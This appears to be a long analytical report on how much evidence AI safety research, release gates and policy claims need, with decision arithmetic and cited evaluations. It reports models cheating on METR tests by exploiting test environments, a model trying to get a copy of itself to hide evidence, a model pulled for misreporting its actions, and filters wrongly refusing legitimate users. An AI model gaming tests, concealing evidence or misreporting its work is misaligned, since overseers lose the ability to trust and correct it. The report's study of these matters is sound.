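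The benefit from tools is also less certain than it looks, because AI agents may soon build research software faster than people can. One contribution to the debate suggested that it can be better to finish ten small projects in six months and then one large project in two more, with AI doing much of the work, than to spend seven months on the large one now. That would favor small studies over big investments in software, as long as the small studies need little software.

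The case for stand-ins has also changed since 2025, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face let researchers study real cases of agents going beyond their limits. Records of these cases are probably better evidence about that danger than an experiment with a weaker model. Researchers still need stand-ins for dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a model that successfully hides its aims from its developers, but these are the dangers for which it is hardest to check whether lessons from stand-ins carry over.

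### When others will build on the result

A weak study is good enough while only the team that ran it relies on it, because that team knows how weak it was and plans to test the idea again. The standard should rise when other teams will build on the result. In the example, 31% of the leads from the 20 small studies are false. If each team that builds on a false lead wastes as much work as one follow-up takes, the original team should do the follow-up before publishing when more than about three other teams are likely to use the result. With ten such teams, publishing an unchecked lead wastes about three follow-ups' worth of work on average, while checking it first takes one.

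Others may also rely on the size of the effect, which small studies overestimate. An idea with a true effect of 0.3 passes the first round only if its measured effect is at least 0.57, nearly twice the true value. A team that only wants to know what to test next can accept this error, but it will mislead anyone who uses the published figure to plan a larger study or choose between two safeguards. The team can reduce the problem by reporting how many ideas it tried and publishing the estimate from the retest instead of the first one.

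Journals do little to catch such errors in this field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, peer review can't keep up with machine learning, so researchers post their papers on preprint servers, and many safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. A preliminary result can therefore spread without an outside check or the details that would show how preliminary it was. Teams can still share early leads quickly if they label them as leads and say what test would confirm them.

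A claim that an idea does not work needs at least as much care, because it can stop other people from trying it. If a team reports that a monitoring technique fails after one weak attempt, others may abandon the technique, and the whole field then misses a lead that only one team would otherwise have missed. Steinhardt would publish a negative result only if it comes with an explanation of the failure. That is a good rule for anything that other researchers might read as a verdict on an approach, but a short note that describes what a team tried without judging the approach could still save others from repeating the attempt.

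The standard should also rise once people start citing an exploratory result as fact, even if the team never meant it that way. By then the team may have moved on, and others may be using the result to make decisions about a model's release or to advise officials. Anyone who cites it for such a purpose should first find out whether anyone has repeated it. If nobody has, they should treat the result as a reason to run a test.

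## Choosing the standard for training and deployment gates

An unrepeated result can be good enough for choosing the next experiment. A gate decides whether a company trains a model, gives it to staff or sells it, and how much evidence that takes depends on the action at stake. Managers can work this out before anyone runs a test:

1. State the threshold, the level of danger at which the action changes.
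2. Write down the action for each result the study could give, including a failed study.
3. Set the date on which the decision is due.
4. Choose the cheapest study that can finish by then and whose possible results lead to different actions.

In the release example, the probability of danger has to be below 9% for the company to sell the model and below about 2% for it to publish the weights. A clear result from the quick test leaves the probability at 5.9%, which is low enough to sell the model but not to publish the weights. Publishing them requires a clear result from the rigorous test, which leaves it at 1.3%.

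The fourth step gives only a minimum standard, so a better study can still be worth the extra effort. If no study can show in time which action is better, the managers must move the decision date or act on what they already believe.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, work through the second step for a common case. A company can test what a model is able to do with its safeguards removed, and how reliably the finished product refuses dangerous requests. Each combination of results leads to a different action:

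| Dangerous abilities without safeguards | Refusal of dangerous requests | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Release on the company's servers or as published weights |
| None found | Weak | Release may still be safe, but strengthen the safeguards before a more capable model |
| Found | Strong | Release on the company's servers with restrictions, and keep the weights private |
| Found | Weak | Do not release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

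If testers find no dangerous abilities, the refusal rate has little effect on this release. Bowen and colleagues would measure it anyway, because the company would learn whether its safeguards would work on a more capable successor. The successor's release is a later decision, so the measurement can often wait. Bowen and colleagues also warn that a refusal test can understate the danger, since attackers keep finding new ways around refusals.

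A company can also test the wrong version of a model. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had reported tests for dangerous capabilities only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place, while customers could easily remove those safeguards by retraining the model on any data they liked. Google could not use those tests to decide whether to allow the retraining.

Gates add least for harms that a company could notice and correct after release, so not every danger needs one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the dangers the company prepares for in advance: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instant or impossible to remedy. The last criterion leaves out these correctable harms.

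Developers can also change their thresholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules altogether in August 2026. Rules go out of date, but a threshold that managers can change in the week of the decision offers little protection against the pressure to release.

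### Before training, before internal use and before release

Company safety policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Before training begins, there is no model to test, so all the evidence consists of forecasts.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made such a forecast in January 2026. She predicted the best model's time horizon, which METR uses to measure software skill. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude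 Opus 4.6, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

Suppose a company would need stronger containment for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Cotra's first forecast gave a 20% chance of such a model by the end of the year. If being unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing needlessly, preparing is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds about 9%. The company should therefore build the containment, even though the expected model falls well short of 40 hours. A forecast can justify preparation even when it is too weak to support a claim that the model will be dangerous.

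Developers can test a model's containment before the model exists. OpenAI now does this continuously with teams of its strongest models, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026). The test results are still partly a forecast, because the next model may be better at escaping than the models used in the tests. But a company can pause training to test an intermediate version, so the evidence at the first gate only has to show that training is safe up to the next check.

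Before internal use, testers have the model itself and need to answer a different question. OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before each move to the next. During research it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Once staff use the model for practical work, the model has more access, and the company depends more on its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. A study of how well the sandbox holds, though right for the research stage, is therefore a poor guide for internal deployment.

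Release gives strangers access to the model, and some of them will try to misuse it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new routes, also needs them during development. Safeguards against the more serious danger are therefore required earlier, when the evidence is weakest, so a company can't wait for evidence as good as it would have at release before acting.

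GPT-6.1 Astra failed at the last of these stages. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems telling the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting honestly which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI gave up relatively little by holding the model back, because its predecessor was less than a month old and still on sale. OpenAI also hopes to train further models from the same base, so much of what it had spent was not wasted.

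### When a wide estimate is enough

An estimate doesn't have to be precise if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. In the release example, if one researcher puts the probability of danger at 20% and another at 80%, both should hold the model, since both figures are above the 9% threshold. They don't need to settle their disagreement before the deadline.

The precision a study needs depends on how far the true value is from the threshold. Suppose a company will restrict any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a certain attack. If a model never succeeds, 14 failed attempts are enough to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 20%. If its true rate is 15%, testers need about 370 attempts for a good chance of showing the same thing, and at 18% they need about 2,400. Testers can therefore start with a short pilot, which may be enough to decide and,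 if it isn't, will show roughly how large the full study must be.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced a very wide estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating on its software tasks than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's submissions contained exploits that revealed details of hidden checks. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

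The time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, and the suite had few to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. More runs would narrow each interval but leave most of the gap between 11.3 and 270, which comes from a choice about scoring. For a gate, the company should make that choice in advance. If the danger is hacking, a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown some of the skill the test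 is meant to measure, and counting the attempt as a failure could lead the company to miss the danger.

METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The range in the table was not enough on its own to support this conclusion, because its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, and a model that could do such tasks half the time might well automate a lot of research. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art. METR needed evidence that the model was well short of full automation, and it could get that without a precise time horizon.

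Later measurements are consistent with that judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), measured public models again, on a new suite that included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so a judgment of this kind needs an expiry date.

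Readers of the June report also have to trust the process behind it. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR also acknowledges that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A narrower estimate can be less useful. In a separate investigation published on November 5, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If a gate required new safeguards once the rate of progress had doubled, the study could not establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, because the interval includes 2, even though the estimate was far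 narrower than any for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company could still decide. If the interval is a fair guide to the uncertainty, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. If missing the threshold is ten times as bad as adding the safeguards too soon, the company should add them whenever that chance is above about 9%, so it should add them here. People will still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, and that the company's own analysis would follow in the coming weeks.

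### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Some gates depend on a failure that testers hope never to see, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. If the model fails in a share p of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is approximately

p = 3 / n

A clean record of 100 trials shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 3,000 clean trials show that it is below about 0.1%. If OpenAI's result of 0% for GPT-6 Astra going beyond its authorized target rested on 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials at 95% confidence, and about 4.6 divided by the number of trials at 99%. Managers should choose the confidence level by weighing the costs of wrongly passing and wrongly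 failing a model, as with any other pass mark.

The company also needs a tolerable failure rate. Suppose the release is worth 10 units over a year in which the model does a million tasks, and each failure does 0.01 units of harm. The harm equals the benefit at 1,000 failures, so the tolerable rate is 0.1%, which takes 3,000 trials without a failure to establish. If each failure did 1 unit of harm, the company would need 300,000 clean trials, and at 100 units it would need 30 million. Counting clean trials works for moderately harmful failures, but no team could run enough of them to rule out a rare catastrophe.

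Adding a second safeguard can reduce the number of trials needed. In the case that calls for 300,000 trials, the company could instead run 3,000 trials of the model and test a monitor on 300 known examples of the failure. If the model never fails, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and if the monitor catches every example, it probably misses fewer than 1% of failures. Together, these bounds imply that at most one task in 100,000 ends in an uncaught failure, and establishing them takes only 3,300 trials. This assumes that the known examples resemble the failures the model would produce, and that the monitor is not weakest on the failures the testers never saw.

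Requiring zero failures also often rejects good models. If a model's true failure rate is a third of the tolerable rate, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 trials gives the same assurance, and the model then passes 65% of the time. The managers have to fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. If they add trials after each failure until the total looks acceptable, the assurance is weaker than the formula implies.

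The trials must also be independent. If a team runs 30 tasks 100 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, the 3,000 runs are good evidence about those tasks but little better than 30 trials as evidence about others. A tenth of other tasks could still cause a failure.

This arithmetic doesn't account for a model that looks safe because it recognizes a test or has learned to hide misbehavior. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model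 is hiding misbehavior, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. When deciding on a release, a company should count a long clean record as strong evidence only if it can also show that its monitors would have caught a failure.

### Adding safeguards before the danger is proven

When no study can rule out a danger in time, a company can apply the safeguards for a higher level of risk without establishing that the model has reached that level. This is called precautionary classification.

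In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against the theft of Claude Opus 4 and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Although Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg brief, the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk.

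OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Astra at a higher level. On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, and on September 1 it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Because OpenAI acted on the suspicion, tighter controls were in place more than three weeks before it reached that conclusion.

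Suppose the company in the release example can add safeguards that cost 3 in engineering and lost customers and prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model. At the prior of 20%, releasing with safeguards has an expected loss of 5 (10% of 20, plus 3), compared with 8 for holding the model and 20 for releasing it without safeguards. Releasing with safeguards is the best of the three options when the probability of danger is between about 3% and 35%.

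A company "cannot rule out" danger from almost any capable model, but the right response depends on how likely the danger is. In this calculation, the safeguards are not worth their cost if the probability is 1%, and if it is 40% they are insufficient and the company should hold the model. A company that classifies a model as a precaution should therefore say roughly how likely it thinks the danger is, so that others can judge whether the response fits.

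Safety filters also block some legitimate users. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest stops 95 attackers and refuses about 10,000 ordinary students and researchers, or more than 100 for each attacker stopped. This may be justified if an attack could kill thousands, but a refused researcher may lose real work, and the company seldom reports that loss. The generally available version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, including some from people who defend networks.

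Companies can reduce wrong refusals over time. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 documentation that it starts with conservative safeguards and improves them based on real use. For this to work, someone has to measure wrong refusals, and the company needs a reason to loosen a filter when they are common.

A stronger objection is that precaution can replace measurement. A test is worth less to a company that already plans to add safeguards. In the example, the option of safeguards cuts the value of the quick test from 2.4 to 1.0 and that of the rigorous test from 6.6 to 3.6, so some reduction in testing is reasonable. But the rigorous test keeps more than half its value, because managers would learn from a flag that safeguards aren't enough, and a clear result would let them drop the safeguards and avoid their cost.

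When a developer stops testing, other people lose more than it does. Officials and rival developers can't learn how fast the danger is growing from a company that labels every model High. Nobody can tell from the label when a model is nearing the next threshold, because a model slightly above High is treated the same as one close to Critical. Precaution works best as a temporary measure with a test already planned. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4, saying it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if the results allowed.

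### Checking the quick tests twice a year

The METR writer who helped run the Active Site trial proposes, as a personal view, a way to keep measuring without delaying every release. Developers would still run quick tests on each new model. Large randomized trials, perhaps twice a year at first, would show whether developers are interpreting those tests correctly. Each trial could cover several models, because adding another model costs little once an organization has recruited the participants. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government safety institutes could run them.

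The main use of such a trial is to improve the next quick test. If a trial starts every six months, a new model waits about three months on average for the next one. The first trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. At that speed, results would come about 11 months after release, when a model with a 12-month life would be almost out of use. Repeat trials should be quicker, but the quick test will stay in use for later models, so most of the trial's value comes from learning how far the quick test's scores can be trusted.

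One or two trials a year can't measure how often a quick test misses a danger, because that would take dozens of models known to be dangerous. But they can show that a score is no longer a reliable sign of danger, as the Active Site trial did for written biology tests. A developer could respond by raising the score at which it becomes concerned, though the trial may understate the danger. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image to the AI systems, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot, and outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

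The proposal applies only when a release is meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the company can tighten them, and the writer thinks a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The slow study has to come first for published weights, and whenever the possible harm between trials is too great or the next trial is too far away. Precautionary safeguards can offset some of the added risk for a hosted model, but users can strip them from a published one.

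The same writer advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Recent filters that block weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company waits for a bad result to begin, it must either keep selling the model without protection or withdraw it while the engineers work.

Suppose the safeguards take six months to build and there is a 20% chance that a trial will find them necessary. Taking the model off sale for those six months loses half a year's benefit, or 5. Building the safeguards ahead of the trial therefore saves 1 on average. This is worthwhile if the expected extra cost, compared with building them only if the trial finds them necessary, is less than 1. The gain is larger if the company would otherwise have kept selling the model without them. Using the safeguards early also gives the company time to find out which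 harmless requests the filters refuse.

The threshold for starting to develop a safeguard should be separate from the threshold for requiring it to work reliably. The first can be much lower, because starting unnecessarily wastes only some engineering time. Each threshold needs a date and a named result.

### Safety cases as a gate for training

Other industries ask for a safety case as well as test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

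After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) called for this approach during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star." OpenAI doubts that these can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

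The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include several conditions that could serve as gates. They advise developers to track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and to set levels at which this would block further work. They say developers should attack their own sandboxes using intermediate versions of the model in training. A monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before a misaligned agent does harm. Agents' transcripts should go into storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them. The guidelines cover only this stage of training and leave internal use and release to other rules.

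The strength of a safety case depends on how its claims combine. Suppose a case has three independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the argument needs all three, it is 86% likely to hold, and the remaining 14% chance of danger is too high for a 9% threshold. If any one claim is enough to prevent harm, the chance that all three fail is about one in 8,000. OpenAI aims for the second structure, with several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. The chance of failure is much higher if the layers share a weakness, for example if a model that can deceive its monitor also learns from the monitor how to escape the sandbox. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time looking for a single cause that could defeat every layer.

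OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Its safety advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An outside reviewer would have less to gain from approving the run but would need access to confidential details.

On December 1, OpenAI proposed a wider version. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the proposal. For the first limit, the company would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase.

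OpenAI favors setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Developers calculate it routinely, so it would add little delay. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more dangerous without its perplexity changing. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Perplexity might be a quick way to tell when a safety case is due, but the company would need other evidence to decide whether training should continue. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

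## Choosing the standard for claims made to policymakers

Managers at a decision gate can ask the people who ran a test what it left out, but a legislator may see only one sentence about the test, in a briefing that also quotes lobbyists. The researchers' claim also reaches readers with very different stakes. An agency deciding whether to hire two evaluators needs far less certainty than a committee drafting a licensing law, so no single standard of evidence suits both. Jeffrey made this point against Rudner.

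A mistake in a law also lasts longer than a mistake in a company's decision, because a company can take a model off its servers in a day but a legislature may need years to amend a statute. The legislature's calendar sets the deadline, and a finding that arrives a week after the final vote usually has to wait for the next bill. Besides harming the law it was about, a wrong claim makes the same officials less likely to believe the researchers next year.

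### When an early claim is worth making

Suppose a research group has a preliminary finding that bears on a bill. The numbers here are invented, as before. If the group publishes before the vote and the claim is right, the law improves by 10. If the claim is wrong, the law gets worse by 5, and officials believe the group less from then on, which costs another 20. Staying silent is worth nothing. With p for the probability that the claim is right, publishing pays if

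10p > 25(1 − p)

so p has to be above 25/35, or 71%. Without the credibility cost, the condition would be 10p > 5(1 − p), and the group should publish whenever p was above 33%, even if the claim was almost twice as likely to be wrong as right.

The credibility loss of 20 has the largest effect on the standard. It could represent ten later claims, each of which would have been worth 4 but has only half its effect on officials who remember the mistake. A group that expects to testify once has no later claims to protect, so it has less reason to be cautious, and officials have reason to discount what it tells them. Other groups also bear part of the loss, because an official misled by one safety group may trust the others less. A group that counts only its own loss will set its standard too low.

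The value of zero assigned to silence is the most doubtful figure, because officials will decide anyway, perhaps on the advice of someone less careful. If the group's silence left the law worse by 5 on average, publishing would be better whenever the claim was more than 57% likely to be correct.

Legislators can reduce the harm from their own mistakes by requiring a review of the law after a year. If that cut the direct harm of a wrong claim from 5 to 1, a group with no reputation at stake should publish when it is more than 9% confident in the claim. But a group that could still lose credibility would need to be 68% confident, only slightly less than before. Officials who want early warnings therefore have to treat honest mistakes leniently as well as write laws that are easy to change.

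### Saying how sure the researchers are

A group can also reduce the credibility it loses if it is wrong by giving the probability along with the claim. Suppose it writes that early tests point to a danger and that it puts the chance of being right at two in three. Officials will rely less on such a claim, so it is worth only 8 if it is right and does only 4 of direct harm if it is wrong. Because they were warned, the loss of credibility is 5 instead of 20. The hedged claim is worth making if its chance of being right is above 53%.

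This table gives the value of each option at four levels of confidence. It assumes that a careful study would settle the question and that the group would then publish the claim only if it was right.

| Probability that the claim is right | Flat claim now | Hedged claim now | Careful answer before the vote | Careful answer after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −11.0 | −2.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 60% | −4.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0 |
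| 80% | 3.0 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 0 |

The flat claim is better than the hedged one only when the group is more than 89% sure. The careful study beats both in every row if it arrives before the vote, but it is worth nothing if it arrives after the law is fixed. A group that is 60% sure should speak now if the careful study has less than a 20% chance of arriving in time. For a group that is 80% sure, that threshold is 58%.

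The group could also publish the hedged claim now, finish the study, and correct itself if necessary. If the study arrived in time, the law would be right even if the early claim was wrong, and the only loss would be the 5 in credibility. At 80% confidence, publishing the early claim as well is worthwhile unless the study has more than about an 82% chance of being on time.

A hedge protects the group only if the official sees it. If there is an even chance that a journalist or staff member drops the hedge, the group needs to be 65% sure of its claim instead of 53%. Putting the probability in the same sentence as the claim is therefore safer than putting it in a section on limitations.

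*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how working groups at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) write assessments by seeking agreement through discussion, without votes. Where they can't agree, they use a standard vocabulary in which each term corresponds to a stated range of probabilities, and they may set out rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try something similar. The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, which is far too slow for AI, but researchers can use its vocabulary without following its schedule.

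The METR writer who helped run the Active Site trial says that heavily caveated science fits poorly with policymakers' demand for "yes/no" answers, and advises them to look at all the evidence instead of one study. The writer also found it useful that forecasters had recorded their predictions before seeing the trial's results. Officials can then see how much a finding changed informed people's views, which is often easier to use than a confidence interval.

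### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that governments commissioned at a summit in 2023, calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. The 2025 edition described the same dilemma. The report doesn't recommend policies.

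The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For dangers that may come with future capabilities, it consists of modeling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A high standard of proof is hardest to meet for these future dangers, and waiting to act on them could be very harmful.

Several people have argued that policymakers should have strong evidence before they act on AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect their statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to dispute them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, because they saw little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado,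 an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing rules only once people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton consider estimates of the probability of an AGI catastrophe meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them.

The strongest reason for waiting is that laws are hard to undo. As in the release example, an irreversible choice can justify waiting even when acting now looks slightly better. A warning sign can also prove weaker than it looked. Chatbots scored high on written virology tests, but the Active Site trial found that they gave beginners no clear benefit on its core laboratory tasks. A strict law based on the written tests might have imposed large costs to prevent a danger that the models of the time hardly increased. Narayanan and Kapoor's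 argument is weaker, because doing nothing also implies a low estimate of the risk.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is itself biased, so a high standard will lead policymakers to systematically neglect some dangers. One cause is selective disclosure. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Another cause is that some harms have no precedent. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, it had flown nine successful missions, which helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the formula for clean trials, nine flights without an accident could rule out only accident rates above about 28%, but anyone who required evidence of past harm would have had no grounds to act.

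Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay rules. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They object to a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors call for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article didn't list. Its publishers later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

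The undisclosed interests are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they don't refute it. The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking kills, which the industry disputed, whereas the evidence for several AI dangers is thin. The comparison fits better where a company withholds evidence.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's later paper accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and calls for researchers to pursue both aggressively so that governments don't set policy without evidence or consensus. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone some rules, but they refuse to postpone rules that would improve that understanding.

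### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying a substantive rule but is a reason to go ahead with a process rule.

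This is the value of information applied to a law. Suppose legislators are considering a strict rule on some AI system. As in the release example, passing it needlessly would cost 10, and failing to pass it when the danger is real would cost 100. If they put the probability of danger at 5%, they should not pass it yet. A reporting duty that revealed the danger as accurately as the quick test would be worth 2.1, so they should adopt it if its total cost to developers and the government would be less than that.

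At a probability of 40%, the same reporting duty would not help legislators decide, because they should pass the strict rule whatever the reports showed. Process rules are therefore most useful when legislators are undecided. An industry that faces a well-founded strict rule may offer to file reports instead, and the evidence-seeking rule then becomes a way to delay the strict one.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind. Such rules could require developers to register their most capable systems, report serious incidents, document their security and shutdown procedures, and commission an independent risk assessment. They could also protect whistleblowers and let courts compare one developer's records with those of its peers. By the authors' count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the goals, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each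 met one, by having a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required an independent assessment.

They expect the burden to be light, because the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. The burden would be heavier for a small company with no compliance staff, but a rule that applies only above a certain training cost or amount of computing power would exempt most small companies. Such thresholds are a poor guide to danger, but a badly drawn one would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban with the same threshold could keep a harmless product off the market.

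Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their models. This produces evidence, because officials gain direct experience of the models and depend less on claims in briefings. But if two of ten developers had a dangerous model and those two declined, the government would test eight harmless models and might conclude that the industry was safe. A law requiring audits would close that gap by covering the developers who decline.

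An executive order is also easy to cancel. Trump overturned his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues noted at the time that this might permanently stall a proposed requirement to report on models and computing power. Being easy to cancel is an advantage for a substantive rule based on weak findings, but mostly a drawback for a rule meant to produce evidence, because officials need several years of comparable reports to see a trend.

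Even a compulsory report can mislead. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, notices 90% of them and reports 18. Another has 50, notices 20% and reports 10. An official who compared only the reports would wrongly conclude that the second company was safer, and the first would learn that careful monitoring makes it look bad. Lawyers already commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. So a reporting rule should also set how hard a company has to look for incidents, and someone outside the company should check.

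### One number in public debate

METR's time horizon, the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, has probably influenced the debate about AI policy more than any other measurement. METR's paper of March 2025 found that it had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks, including more long ones, and reported a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

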